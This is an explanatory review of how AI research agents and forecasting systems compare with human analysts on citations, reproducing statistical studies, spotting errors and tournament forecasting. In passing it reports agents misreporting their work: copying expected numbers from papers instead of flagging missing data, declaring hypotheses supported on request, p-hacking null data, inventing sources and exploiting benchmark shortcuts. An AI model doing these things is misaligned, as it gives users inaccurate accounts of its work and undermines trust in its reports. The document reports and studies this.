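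Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined where such errors enter a report. Many research tools consist of several agents. Some search and summarise, others write notes, and one, called the orchestrator, assembles the report. In three open-source tools, agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1–15% of sampled sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that combined all the documents from a search made mistakes in 62%.

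AI-Q's orchestrator introduced 85% of the errors in the final reports. About a third of its errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as relying on a note with no source. The researchers then told the orchestrator not to use uncited notes and gave it extracts from the original pages instead of another agent's notes. Together these changes raised the share of claims with adequate citations by only about five percentage points.

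Requiring exact quotations might help more. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), models had to back medical claims with quotations from a source. Among the claims for which GPT-4.1 mini gave quotations, more than a quarter had none that matched the source. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash backed at least 98% of their claims with matching quotations. An exact quotation may still not support the claim, but the reader can check this without searching a long document.

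The table gives error rates by model and audit date. The rates aren't directly comparable because the tasks and definitions differ.

| Audit | System | Source missing or invented | Claim not supported by its source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues, April 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent | 13.3% | Not measured |
| Rao and colleagues, April 2026 | OpenAI research agent | 3.5% | Not measured |
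| Onweller and colleagues, May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 1.3% | 23% |
| Onweller and colleagues, May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro with search | 5.9% | 52% |
| Onweller and colleagues, May 2026 | GPT-5.4 with search | 0.0% | 52% |
| Jeong, June 2026 | Several agents with biomedical databases | 0.7% | 11–16% |
| Topaz and colleagues, September 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 from memory | 10.2% | Not measured |
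| *NitiBench+*, November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 from memory | 0.02% | Not measured |

The best systems clearly invent fewer sources than they used to. There is no similar decline in citations of real sources that don't support the claim, and none of the audits that measured this in research agents included the models released since the summer of 2026. The audits also didn't apply the same test to human reports. Topaz and colleagues note that faulty references are also common in peer-reviewed medical papers, so a professional wouldn't necessarily score close to 100%.

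### What citation checks can't find

An audit of citations can overlook unreliable sources as well as missing evidence. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey published in August 2026, concludes that no current benchmark checks every step from the claim to the citation, the cited passage and the reliability of the source.

A newer model won't necessarily fill gaps in the evidence. A better agent may search more widely, but it can't find information that its sources don't contain, as the disaster reports showed. The remedy is often to give the system access to better sources, or to have a person get the missing information by phone.

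Tests that supply the evidence, or even a choice of answers, can make AI analysts look more capable than they would be at work. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* contrasts two tests in cybersecurity. In one, GPT-4o answered 91% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with an average of 72% for 30 human experts. In the other, models had to work as threat-intelligence analysts do, sorting through a stream of public material, searching for more and writing a report. No model described complex attackers or wrote reports to a standard that analysts would accept.

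The survey appeared in July 2026, so the newest models may do better. More than 20 of the 74 studies it reviewed named hallucination as a concern, but only one had measured the rate in a working system for public-source intelligence. That rate was 4%, under favourable conditions that other researchers couldn't reproduce.

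## How well do AI agents carry out and check statistical research?

Statistical research is easier to grade than most analysis, because some of its steps have a right answer. Suppose a study follows 200 foundries, half of which took a government loan. Ten of the 100 borrowers and 20 of the 100 others failed, and the study reports that loans halve the risk of failure. Anyone with the data and code can rerun the analysis and should get the same failure rates, 10% and 20%.

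Whether the loans saved any foundries is a matter of judgement. The government may have lent only to firms with healthy accounts, which would have failed less often anyway. The code may also contain a mistake, such as counting foundries that vanished from the company register as survivors, and still reproduce the published table. To spot that mistake, someone has to ask what a missing entry means.

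### Rerunning published analyses

A result is reproducible if the original data and code produce the published numbers. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested two coding agents, which write and run code on their own, on 221 tasks from 54 papers. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right for 78% of the papers, and Codex did so for 36%.

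Part of the difference came from fixing broken code. Research code often refers to folders on its author's computer or needs missing software. Claude Code fixed every such problem, while Codex gave no answer for 17.8% of the tasks. Memory of the papers probably doesn't explain the results, because Claude Code could fully identify only 11% of the anonymised papers and did just as well on papers published after its training data ended.

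Apart from ten deliberately impossible tasks, the researchers included only results they had reproduced themselves, so the agents would do worse on a random sample of papers. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Computational Reproducibility Checks*, an undated study of 16 papers from 2025, GPT-5.5 reproduced 73% of the target results when it had the original code. Having the code raised the success rate of the study's two agents by 30 percentage points.

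Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, show why the code matters so much. They asked Claude Code (now with Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) to reproduce 72 estimates from a 2014 paper on immigration and support for social policy. When given the code, both agents matched every estimate. The only discrepancy was an apparent misprint in the paper, which marked one result with two significance stars instead of one.

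With only a description of the methods, the agents almost never matched the exact numbers, but they got the direction and significance right for 69% (Claude Code) and 78% (Codex) of the estimates. The paper left out several choices, such as how to handle 999,996, the code for "no answer" in one survey's income data, so a person working from the same description would also have had to guess.

*LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (Kubota, Yakura and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for replicating papers without code and uses it to reproduce key results from Bryson (1996), a classic paper in cultural sociology. A language model extracts the method from the paper and the data's codebook, then writes and runs the code. A model then scores the match with the published table from 0 to 100, lists the differences and revises the code, until the score reaches 95 or the system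 runs out of attempts. This is useful for finding choices the paper doesn't report, but the system could also settle on wrong choices that happen to produce the published numbers.

### How much time an agent saves

CORE-Bench is a set of tasks in which AI agents try to reproduce the results of papers in computer science, medicine and social science. In its hardest version, an agent gets a paper's code and data but no instructions for setting up the software. The best agent solved 19% of these tasks when the benchmark came out in 2024, according to Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues.

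Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, read agents' logs and found 15 faulty tasks and 20 that allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a file already in the folder. After they repaired the benchmark, agents still did extremely well, with Opus 4.6 solving all 39 tasks in one setup and GPT-5.4 solving up to 97%. But the software around the model made a large difference. At the same reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the tasks in Codex and 51% in CORE-Agent.

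They also measured whether an agent helps people reproduce results. Five evaluators with master's degrees in data science tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 machine learning and social science papers. Two or three evaluators attempted each paper, and the researchers randomly assigned who worked alone and who worked with Codex running GPT-5.4. There were 25 sessions of each kind, each limited to three hours.

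Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. That probably understates the benefit, because five of the sessions without the agent hit the time limit and none of the sessions with it did. The agent did the whole job without help in 19 of its 25 sessions once the evaluator had started it. In one of the other six, it made major errors and a person had to redirect it.

The experiment measured speed rather than correctness, since nobody had independently established what each paper's code should produce. The evaluators also co-wrote the study. Still, a twofold speedup is plausible for this kind of work, because much of the time is spent installing software and finding the right script, and the evaluators said the agent helped most with setting up and running the code.

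### Looking for errors in published research

The best comparison of how well people and AI check research is a randomised trial by Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. At seven one-day events between February and November 2024, they assigned 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, and some could use ChatGPT as they liked. The AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and were not allowed to read the article, data or code themselves. The main models were GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

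Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published paper, look for coding errors and propose two robustness checks, which are extra analyses that test whether a conclusion holds up. The researchers counted an error as major if it could in theory affect the paper's claims.

| Outcome | Human-only (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
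| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The differences in minor errors could be due to chance, but the human-only teams found significantly more major errors than either of the other groups. One paper in the trial used a terrorism dataset that covered only members of the European Union. It recorded zero attacks for countries in the years before they joined, when it should have treated those years as missing. Other errors included joining two datasets in a way that duplicated some rows. An earlier version of the study suggested that AI-led teams missed errors like these because the code runs normally and only someone who understands what the data mean can see the mistake.

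The final results don't fit that explanation very well, though it is plausible. The AI-led teams' shortfall was clearest for errors in the regression analysis and for transcription errors, such as an article that reports −0.034 where the code gives 0.034. Spotting a sign error like that doesn't require knowledge of terrorism data. For errors in preparing the data, such as turning a missing year into a zero, the difference between the AI-led and human-only teams was not significant. The AI-led teams may have checked less because they spent so long getting the code to run.

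The human teams were far from thorough. The average team across all three groups missed 85% of the known errors, and the miss rate was about 15 percentage points higher for AI-led teams than for human-only teams.

It is also unclear why the AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as the human-only teams. They may have deferred to ChatGPT instead of reading the code closely. If so, the teams that used ChatGPT least should have found more errors than those that used it most, but they found somewhat fewer, although the difference could be chance. The human-only teams' advantage was also concentrated among teams using the statistical program Stata.

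Brodeur and colleagues call their AI-led result a lower bound on what AI could do. The 37% figure is certainly out of date, since both this trial and the later tests of coding agents used papers whose results were known to reproduce. No one seems to have repeated the trial with current agents, so we don't have an updated figure for major errors.

### Many agents with the same dataset

Human analysts often get different answers from the same data, as 29 teams did when they studied red cards in football. In several experiments, AI agents also disagreed, even though copies of a model share the same training.

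Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, used four models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, to run 4,946 analyses of three datasets, one of which was the football data. An AI auditor read each transcript and rejected a third of the analyses for problems such as inventing results or estimating the wrong quantity. The remaining analyses still differed on whether the data supported the hypothesis, even though the researchers had told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate.

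*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) traced disagreements among AI agents to particular choices in their analyses. Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading data for a large American investment fund and asked six questions, such as whether trading volume had risen. Agents that measured volume in dollars found that it had grown by about 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it had fallen by 4.6% a year. Both answers are right, because the share price rose. The choice between dollars and shares explained 95% of the variation in the agents' answers about volume.

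The agents used a narrower range of methods than people. All 150 fitted a trend line, whereas 58% of the human teams in an earlier study with similar questions calculated relative changes. The wording of the agents' instructions may partly explain this. Methods also differed between models. To measure market efficiency, every Opus 4.6 agent used one statistic and 87% of the Sonnet 4.6 agents used another. Someone who asks one model the same question ten times may therefore get ten similar answers and mistake them for strong evidence.

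Reviewing one another's work didn't help the agents agree. After reading other agents' reviews, 42% changed a measure, but their answers remained about as spread out. Each agent then saw the five top-rated reports. Of the agents that had measured volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents were copying rather than working out which measure was better.

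Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues asked AI agents to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied. They ran each agent 20 times and compared the results with those of 20 of the human teams. Each analysis produced many estimates, and most were not statistically significant.

| Analysts | Significant negative effect | Not significant | Significant positive effect |
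|---|---|---|---|
| 20 human teams | 22% | 59% | 19% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 23% | 61% | 16% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 19% | 77% | 4% |

Codex's results were spread much like the human teams', while Claude Code's were more concentrated around no effect. On this question, the agents' estimates were about as good as the human teams'.

The agents' conclusions were easier to manipulate than their estimates. When the researchers told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, while its estimates hardly changed. The agent had mostly dropped the rule it would otherwise have used to draw a conclusion from its estimates, so a reader could check every number in such a report without finding an error.

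It is less clear whether an agent also follows a user's opinions without being told to. In this study, giving the agents an anti-immigration view changed their methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), however, agents with opposing beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data in four fields. Bertran and colleagues found that telling agents a hypothesis was plausible or implausible had only a modest effect, while telling them to look for support had a much larger one.

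### Finding effects in random data

The newest models can still report false findings when a user asks for a compelling result. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there is no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is 0.05 or lower. An analysis chosen in advance should therefore produce a significant result from such data about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported one 54% of the time, and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%.

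The agents tried several analyses and reported one that looked good. Even if every calculation was correct, the p-value could be misleading because it didn't account for the other analyses. Some agents adjusted for the number of analyses they had tried, but this didn't solve the problem because they had also chosen which analyses to try after looking at the data.

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that wouldn't work on a person. They reset the agent and run it again on many subsamples of the data, to see whether it prefers its chosen analysis when the result looks good. The selection multiplier, λ, is

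λ = (how often it picks the analysis when the result looks at least as good) / (how often it picks the analysis overall).

By Bayes' theorem, the corrected p-value is λ times the reported one. Suppose an agent reports a p-value of 0.03 for the effect of loans on foundries. If it picks that analysis in 40% of all reruns but in 80% of those where the result looks at least as good, λ is 80/40, or 2, and the corrected p-value is 0.06, which is no longer significant. In simulations, the correction reduced the false-alarm rate to about 5%.

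The experiment had no human comparison, and a researcher given the same request might also search until they found something. The outcome also depends heavily on the request, because an agent that has to follow a fully specified plan cannot choose a flattering analysis.

### Can current agents tell when something is wrong?

In 2024, AI-led teams were worse than people at both running analyses and finding faults in them. Agents have since largely caught up at running analyses, at least for papers with usable code and data. The evidence is mixed on whether they have caught up at finding faults.

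The reproduction test by Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues included ten impossible tasks, where the data or code was missing and the right answer was to say so. Both agents did this every time when they had only the study's files. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code's success rate fell to 63% and Codex's to 90%, because they tended to copy the expected number from the paper. Ten tasks is a small sample, but an agent that does this can't be relied on to check published results.

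Agents are also poor at judging whether their own work is correct. Across repeated runs of five models on CORE-Bench, Nadgir and colleagues found that agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%. Their confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a user couldn't rely on it to decide which results to check.

Agents do better when checking is their only job. After the trading experiment, Gao and Xiao built a system in which one agent lists the reasonable ways to analyse a paper's data, a second rules out invalid ones, a third runs the rest and a fourth reviews the code. They applied it to ten studies from a leading management journal, at a median cost of $56 each. The system reproduced the main result of every paper. It then calculated the share of alternative analyses that gave a significant effect in the same direction.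 That share was zero for two papers and 78% for the main outcome of the most robust paper.

Some of the objections concerned the kind of judgement that rerunning code can't replace. In one paper, the authors had selected their sample using something that the treatment they were studying could have changed, and the agent that checked for validity rejected that choice. In the foundry example, the equivalent would be including only firms whose sales grew after the loan, which could distort the comparison with firms that didn't borrow. The code reviewer also found about 45 serious problems in the other agents' work, including an invalid, mislabelled statistical test, before any person had reviewed it.

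These results suggest that current agents can notice conceptual mistakes that GPT-4o would probably have missed. But Gao and Xiao warn that the agents can be wrong, and the study didn't measure how many faults the agents overlooked or compare their performance with that of human reviewers. Repeating the 2024 trial would be a good way to find out, but it would need new papers because the errors in the original ones are now public and a model could have learned about them in training.

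## Are AI forecasts less accurate than those of the best human forecasters?

Until mid-2025, AI systems usually did clearly worse than the best human forecasters, but in 2026 the best systems roughly caught up on the kinds of questions used in forecasting tournaments. Forecasting is the branch of analysis where conclusions are scored against what happens, so a forecaster gains nothing from polish. If a two-page report and a one-line note both give a foundry a 70% chance of failing, they get the same score.

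### How events grade a forecast

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared error of the forecast probability, so lower is better. If the event happens, a forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and a forecast of 60% scores 0.16. If it doesn't, they score 0.64 and 0.36. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The score rewards honesty. Suppose the true chance that the foundry will fail is p, and the forecaster reports q. The expected score is

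p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when q equals p. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who reports 70% can expect a score of 0.21, and one who reports 90% can expect 0.25. The other term, p(1 − p), is unavoidable luck. It is largest for events with a probability near 50%, so forecasters can be compared fairly only if they answer the same questions or their scores are adjusted for difficulty.

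Superforecasters and Metaculus's Pro Forecasters usually serve as the human standard. Superforecasters were originally the most accurate participants in the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Philip Tetlock, who had earlier found that political experts forecast poorly, helped to lead the project. Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast public questions, chooses its Pros for their record on the site and for explaining their forecasts clearly.

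### Bots against the Pros

Metaculus runs the best live comparison. In the tournaments described in Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), developers enter AI forecasting bots for prize money, and the Pros answer a subset of the same questions. A bot is usually one or more language models with software that searches the news, asks the models for several forecasts and combines them. A typical question in spring 2026 was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

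That spring, the Pros had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes and couldn't see what the Pros had said. Metaculus formed a team from the ten bots that did best on questions the Pros didn't answer, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through luck on the shared questions. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

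The head-to-head score for a question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability),

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. If the bots give the foundry a 60% chance of failing, the Pros give it 80% and it fails, the score is 100 × ln(0.6/0.8), or about −29. If it survives, the score is 100 × ln(0.4/0.2), or about +69. Zero means the teams did equally well. An average of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, since e^(−0.20) is about 0.82.

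The scores below come from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and the third column converts them in the same way.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Probability given to the actual outcome, compared with Pros | Pros significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 11% less | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 9% less | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 16% less | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 18% less | Yes |
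| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% less | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% less | No |

The Pros and the bots may still differ in accuracy, even though the measured difference wasn't statistically significant. In spring, with 99 shared questions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the Pros could have had a modest real lead or the bots a small one. The Pros did better on 64% of those questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The change in the gap from spring to summer was also too small to distinguish from chance, though the narrowing since 2025 is much clearer.

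Individual Pros still have an edge over individual bots. In summer, four of the ten Pros ranked above every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. Luck affects these individual rankings more than the team scores, and nobody knew in advance which four Pros would rank highest. In spring, Metaculus also ranked forecasters by total points, which counted against bots that missed questions.

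The results for the top ten bots don't apply to AI in general. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros. Metaculus also runs simple bots that send a news summary and a standard prompt to a single model. One of these came second in Q2 2025, but the best of them placed 18th of 173 in spring 2026, because other developers had built better systems around their models. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that a simple bot running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd among the 54 most active forecasters in that spring's Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to the public. A director who asks an ordinary chatbot about the foundry is unlikely to get forecasts as good as the Pros'.

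### Parity with superforecasters

The other main comparison is ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Half its questions are "dataset questions", which software generates from series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market questions" about public events, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people and AI systems were statistically tied, after a system from the company Preseen came third in the spring Metaculus Cup. The Forecasting Research Institute responded the same month with *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another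 model turn them into a final answer.

FRI tested whether each leading system differed in accuracy from the superforecasters' median forecast. None of the differences was statistically significant (p = 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind). Cassi was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. FRI considers this important because market questions often require judgement about one-off events, while dataset questions suit a machine that can look up a lot of data quickly. On a preliminary ranking of dataset questions alone, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters.

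FRI said the results were more consistent with AI matching people than with AI outperforming them. It also acknowledged that its superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024, and that its statistical method for comparing them with newer systems becomes less reliable over time.

### A human baseline from 2024

A week later, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that FRI was comparing steadily improving AI systems with forecasts people had made once, in July 2024. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to their usual method. Good Judgment cites randomised research in which teams consistently outperformed individuals.

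The old baseline may still be fair, because people's forecasting ability may not have changed much in two years. The bigger problem is that people and AI systems answered different questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found from ForecastBench's public data that only 57 of the market questions the superforecasters answered had been resolved, while some AI entries had more than 3,000. FRI adjusts for difficulty by comparing each forecast's error with the market's error on the same question. Dominus found that the superforecasters' mix of questions had almost no effect on this comparison.

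The objection about working alone is stronger, but harder to reconcile with the Metaculus results. The Pros answered their questions in 2026, could read one another's reasoning, and still scored about the same as the bots. Good Judgment cited Metaculus as reporting that the Pros led in every season "by a large margin". They did in several earlier seasons, but not in spring or summer 2026.

A reader's comment on an earlier ForecastBench post, *How well can large language models predict the future*, made the opposite complaint, that the benchmark favored the humans. It compared a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, and a crowd's median is usually more accurate than most of its members. But systems such as Cassi's now combine several models too.

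FRI plans a new round with superforecasters in the fall of 2026, which should resolve the problem of the comparison's age. Good Judgment says that repeating the same design would only bring the comparison up to date. It wants a contest with continuous updating, longer time horizons and questions chosen by real decision-makers. It also reports that AI hasn't matched superforecasters in its client work, but it describes that sample as small and has a commercial interest in the answer.

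### Did the forecasters copy the market?

For market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, which can be read as a probability. When a contract that pays a dollar if the foundry fails trades at 70 cents, traders collectively put the chance of failure at about 70%. A forecaster could repeat that number and score well without knowing anything about foundries.

Good Judgment noted that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been given, and that FRI's July post didn't address this problem. Dominus tried to measure how much forecasters improved on the market price. Of 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

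These entries were compared with the price on the date their forecasts were due. Dominus describes them as losing to the price they were shown, but that price was ten days older and less accurate (a Brier score of 0.0843, against 0.0767 for the later price), so the actual test was harder. FRI told Dominus that the later price is the right standard for entries with tools, since they can look up new information. In a simpler comparison with the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard would have done at least as well by copying it. The other quarter did better, though some may have been lucky.

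Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. When Dominus tested each alone, both did significantly better than the later price, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Testing them alone is reasonable because others had singled them out before the analysis. On ForecastBench's index, where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 50, copying the older price would score 70.9. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6. The superforecasters had the price too, and some mentioned it in their explanations. The objection therefore weakens the claim that market questions measure independent judgement, but it applies to people as well as to AI.

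Seeing the market price helps weaker systems a lot. When FRI ran its own basic models on the same questions, they scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. They would have scored even higher by submitting the price unchanged. The evidence is less clear for the top systems. In one anonymous entry, 67% of forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market price. But about half of all market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, so a forecaster working independently would often have landed close to the price too.

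The Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions going back to November 2024. According to Good Judgment's summary, the AI did about as well as the market but no better, and its explanation of one forecast included the statement that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the September 2025 decision, the superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, the market was in the low 90s and the AI briefly fell below 90%. The cut happened, so the superforecasters scored best, but one correct forecast is little evidence that 100% was justified.

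People can sometimes beat a prediction market by more than luck would suggest, though the latest example is small. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for its forecasters on 16 races, better than the prediction market Polymarket's 0.101. Those figures assumed a Democratic win in Alaska, where the race was still too close to call, but the superforecasters led either way. In Iowa, they gave the winner a 52% chance, compared with 43% on Polymarket, and that race accounts for about two fifths of the gap. The comparison didn't include an AI system.

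### What accuracy shows about rigour

A forecaster can be accurate without studying the case closely. Suppose 5% of foundries fail each year. Someone who gives every foundry a 5% chance of failing, without reading any accounts, can expect a Brier score of 0.0475, which is better than the Canadian intelligence analysts' 0.074. The score is low because the questions are easy, and identical forecasts don't help the purchasing director tell a healthy foundry from one that is running out of cash.

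A forecaster can score well by using base rates, copying market prices or researching thoroughly, but these methods would fail in different circumstances. Base rates mislead when the case is unusual. A forecaster can't copy a price when there is no market, as there wouldn't be for a private foundry. Research should carry over better to new questions, if the information exists.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, once wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year later, he changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). He thinks research is now a large part of AI's advantage, because people often use intuition when a full analysis would take too long, whereas an AI system can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic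 for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. These examples would count as a thorough information search under Zelik and colleagues' eight attributes, but they come from someone with a stake in the company.

Metaculus has some evidence that reasoning matters too. In spring 2026, it ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, with otherwise similar bots, and all eight scored better at the higher setting. The comparisons used the same questions, so they aren't fully independent. Still, the results suggest that the bots did more than repeat a price or a base rate, since extra reasoning would help little with that.

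These findings make it unlikely that the top systems are only copying. They don't show how much research contributed to any particular forecast, because tournaments score only the forecasts. A good record is a reason to take a system's 70% forecast seriously on similar questions. The director would have to read the system's research to find out whether it covered the foundry's loan.

### Are the explanations as good as the numbers?

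Forecasting systems often supply a rationale, a written explanation of how they arrived at a probability. De Neufville points out that decision-makers need one because they have to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less so. A director who sees only the 70% wouldn't know that it depends on the loan, and so wouldn't know to call the bank.

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, has released a rare public collection of explanations for AI forecasts, *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). It contains rationales from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch alongside forecasts from Metaculus users and, for six events, from experts. Readers can check whether a rationale includes a base rate, a rival scenario or a date that matters. Bright Line Watch doesn't grade the rationales, and the forecasts were made on different dates.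 Mantic made its forecasts on 16 June, while experts could answer until 27 July, with up to six more weeks of news to draw on.

Other studies have graded AI rationales, mostly with LLM judges. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) scored models on five parts of their reasoning: choice of sources, extraction of evidence, synthesis, recognition of uncertainty, and whether the prediction followed from the reasoning. GPT-5 made better predictions than Gemini 2.5 Flash and scored 0.95 points higher on synthesis and 0.30 higher on whether the prediction followed from the reasoning. It led by only 0.12 on choice of sources and had no lead on extraction of evidence.

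This suggests that the weaker model found similar evidence but was worse at combining it, like an analyst who notes the foundry's falling cash and the loan but doesn't compare the dates. Human graders checked 170 predictions and gave similar scores, with average differences of less than half a point on a scale that went up to four. Differences of that size make the smaller gaps between models hard to interpret. The study compared models only with one another, so it can't show whether they reason better or worse than people.

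LLM judges may not be dependable enough for such comparisons. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), three researchers and an LLM judge used the same rubric to grade 60 written answers. The judge's scores differed from the researchers' by an average of 0.75 points on a ten-point scale, but the correlation was only 0.34. A likely explanation is that most answers got similar scores, so a judge could be close on average and still be poor at picking out the better ones.

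The largest study of forecasters' reasoning, *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026), analysed 55,463 rationales written by people in the tournament that produced the first superforecasters. GPT-4o checked each rationale for 60 patterns, such as statistical reasoning, extreme confidence and oversimplification, and marked each pattern as absent, partly present or clearly present. A statistical model combined these marks into one quality score. The researchers compared this score with how much more or less accurate each forecast was than the median of the 11 forecasts before it.

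For single forecasts, the correlation between the quality of the rationale and accuracy was 0.19, so quality explained about 4% of the variation in accuracy. Luck prevents any such correlation from being high. In a later test on part of the same data, the quality score predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the forecaster's record from the previous year. When the researchers averaged each person's rationales and results over a season, the correlation rose to 0.51.

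A bad rationale was a useful warning that a forecast might be inaccurate, but forecasts with excellent rationales were hardly more accurate than those with average ones. Among nine equal groups of forecasts ranked by the quality of their rationales, the worst group trailed the crowd by an average of 0.13 Brier points. The gap was only 0.04 in the third-worst group and shrank little further as rationales improved.

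Human readers were worse than the automatic score at predicting accuracy. Other forecasters had rated 5,190 rationales for usefulness, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.07 with the accuracy of single forecasts, compared with 0.23 for the automatic score. The ratings correlated much more strongly with the rationales' length (0.62), although length had almost no relation to accuracy. In a separate, more recent dataset, however, readers predicted the accuracy of single forecasts about as well as the automatic score did.

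Karvetski and colleagues' markers may work less well on AI rationales. Half of the human rationales were 35 words or shorter, and a person in a hurry may reveal weak reasoning by leaving things out. A language model can easily add a base rate, a rival scenario and a paragraph on uncertainty to any forecast. Intelligence analysts who used ACH could similarly fill in a worksheet without choosing the right tribe more often. The model's stated reasoning may also have had little influence on the probability it gave.

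There is good evidence that the best AI systems' forecasts are about as accurate as those of top human forecasters, but very little evidence about whether their explanations are as good. The most informative comparison would have graders assess AI and human rationales for the same questions without knowing the author or the outcome. Nobody seems to have published one.

### Short questions with clear answers

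Tournament questions have to resolve soon and without dispute. Metaculus's spring questions opened between January and April 2026 and resolved by the end of May. This format suits a question about the average price of petrol in April better than one about how a new technology will affect an industry in ten years. A system that is good at the first kind of question may also be good at the second, but scores from a single season can't show whether it is.

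Good Judgment objects that even ForecastBench's market questions can be answered from databases. One example is whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup. Good Judgment's clients ask about new political situations and emerging risks, where there is less data to look up. AI's speed at research may help less on such questions, though people also have less information to use.

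The foundry question falls in between. It has a one-year deadline, and the director can define failure as bankruptcy or a month without deliveries. An AI system could find the base rate and read the filed accounts at least as well as most analysts. But the bank and the other customers hold much of the remaining evidence, and tournaments built on public information don't test whether a forecaster would think to phone them.

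## How does AI work compare when professionals judge it blind?

In blind comparisons, professionals now usually rate AI work on self-contained office tasks as at least equal to a human expert's. On commissioned design and media projects, judges who know which work is human still reject most of what AI produces. Only a few studies have had people assess depth, and in those the AI work was often accurate but generic.

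Blind comparison stops graders from marking a report up or down because a machine wrote it, but they may still reward length or neat formatting.

### Office tasks from experienced professionals

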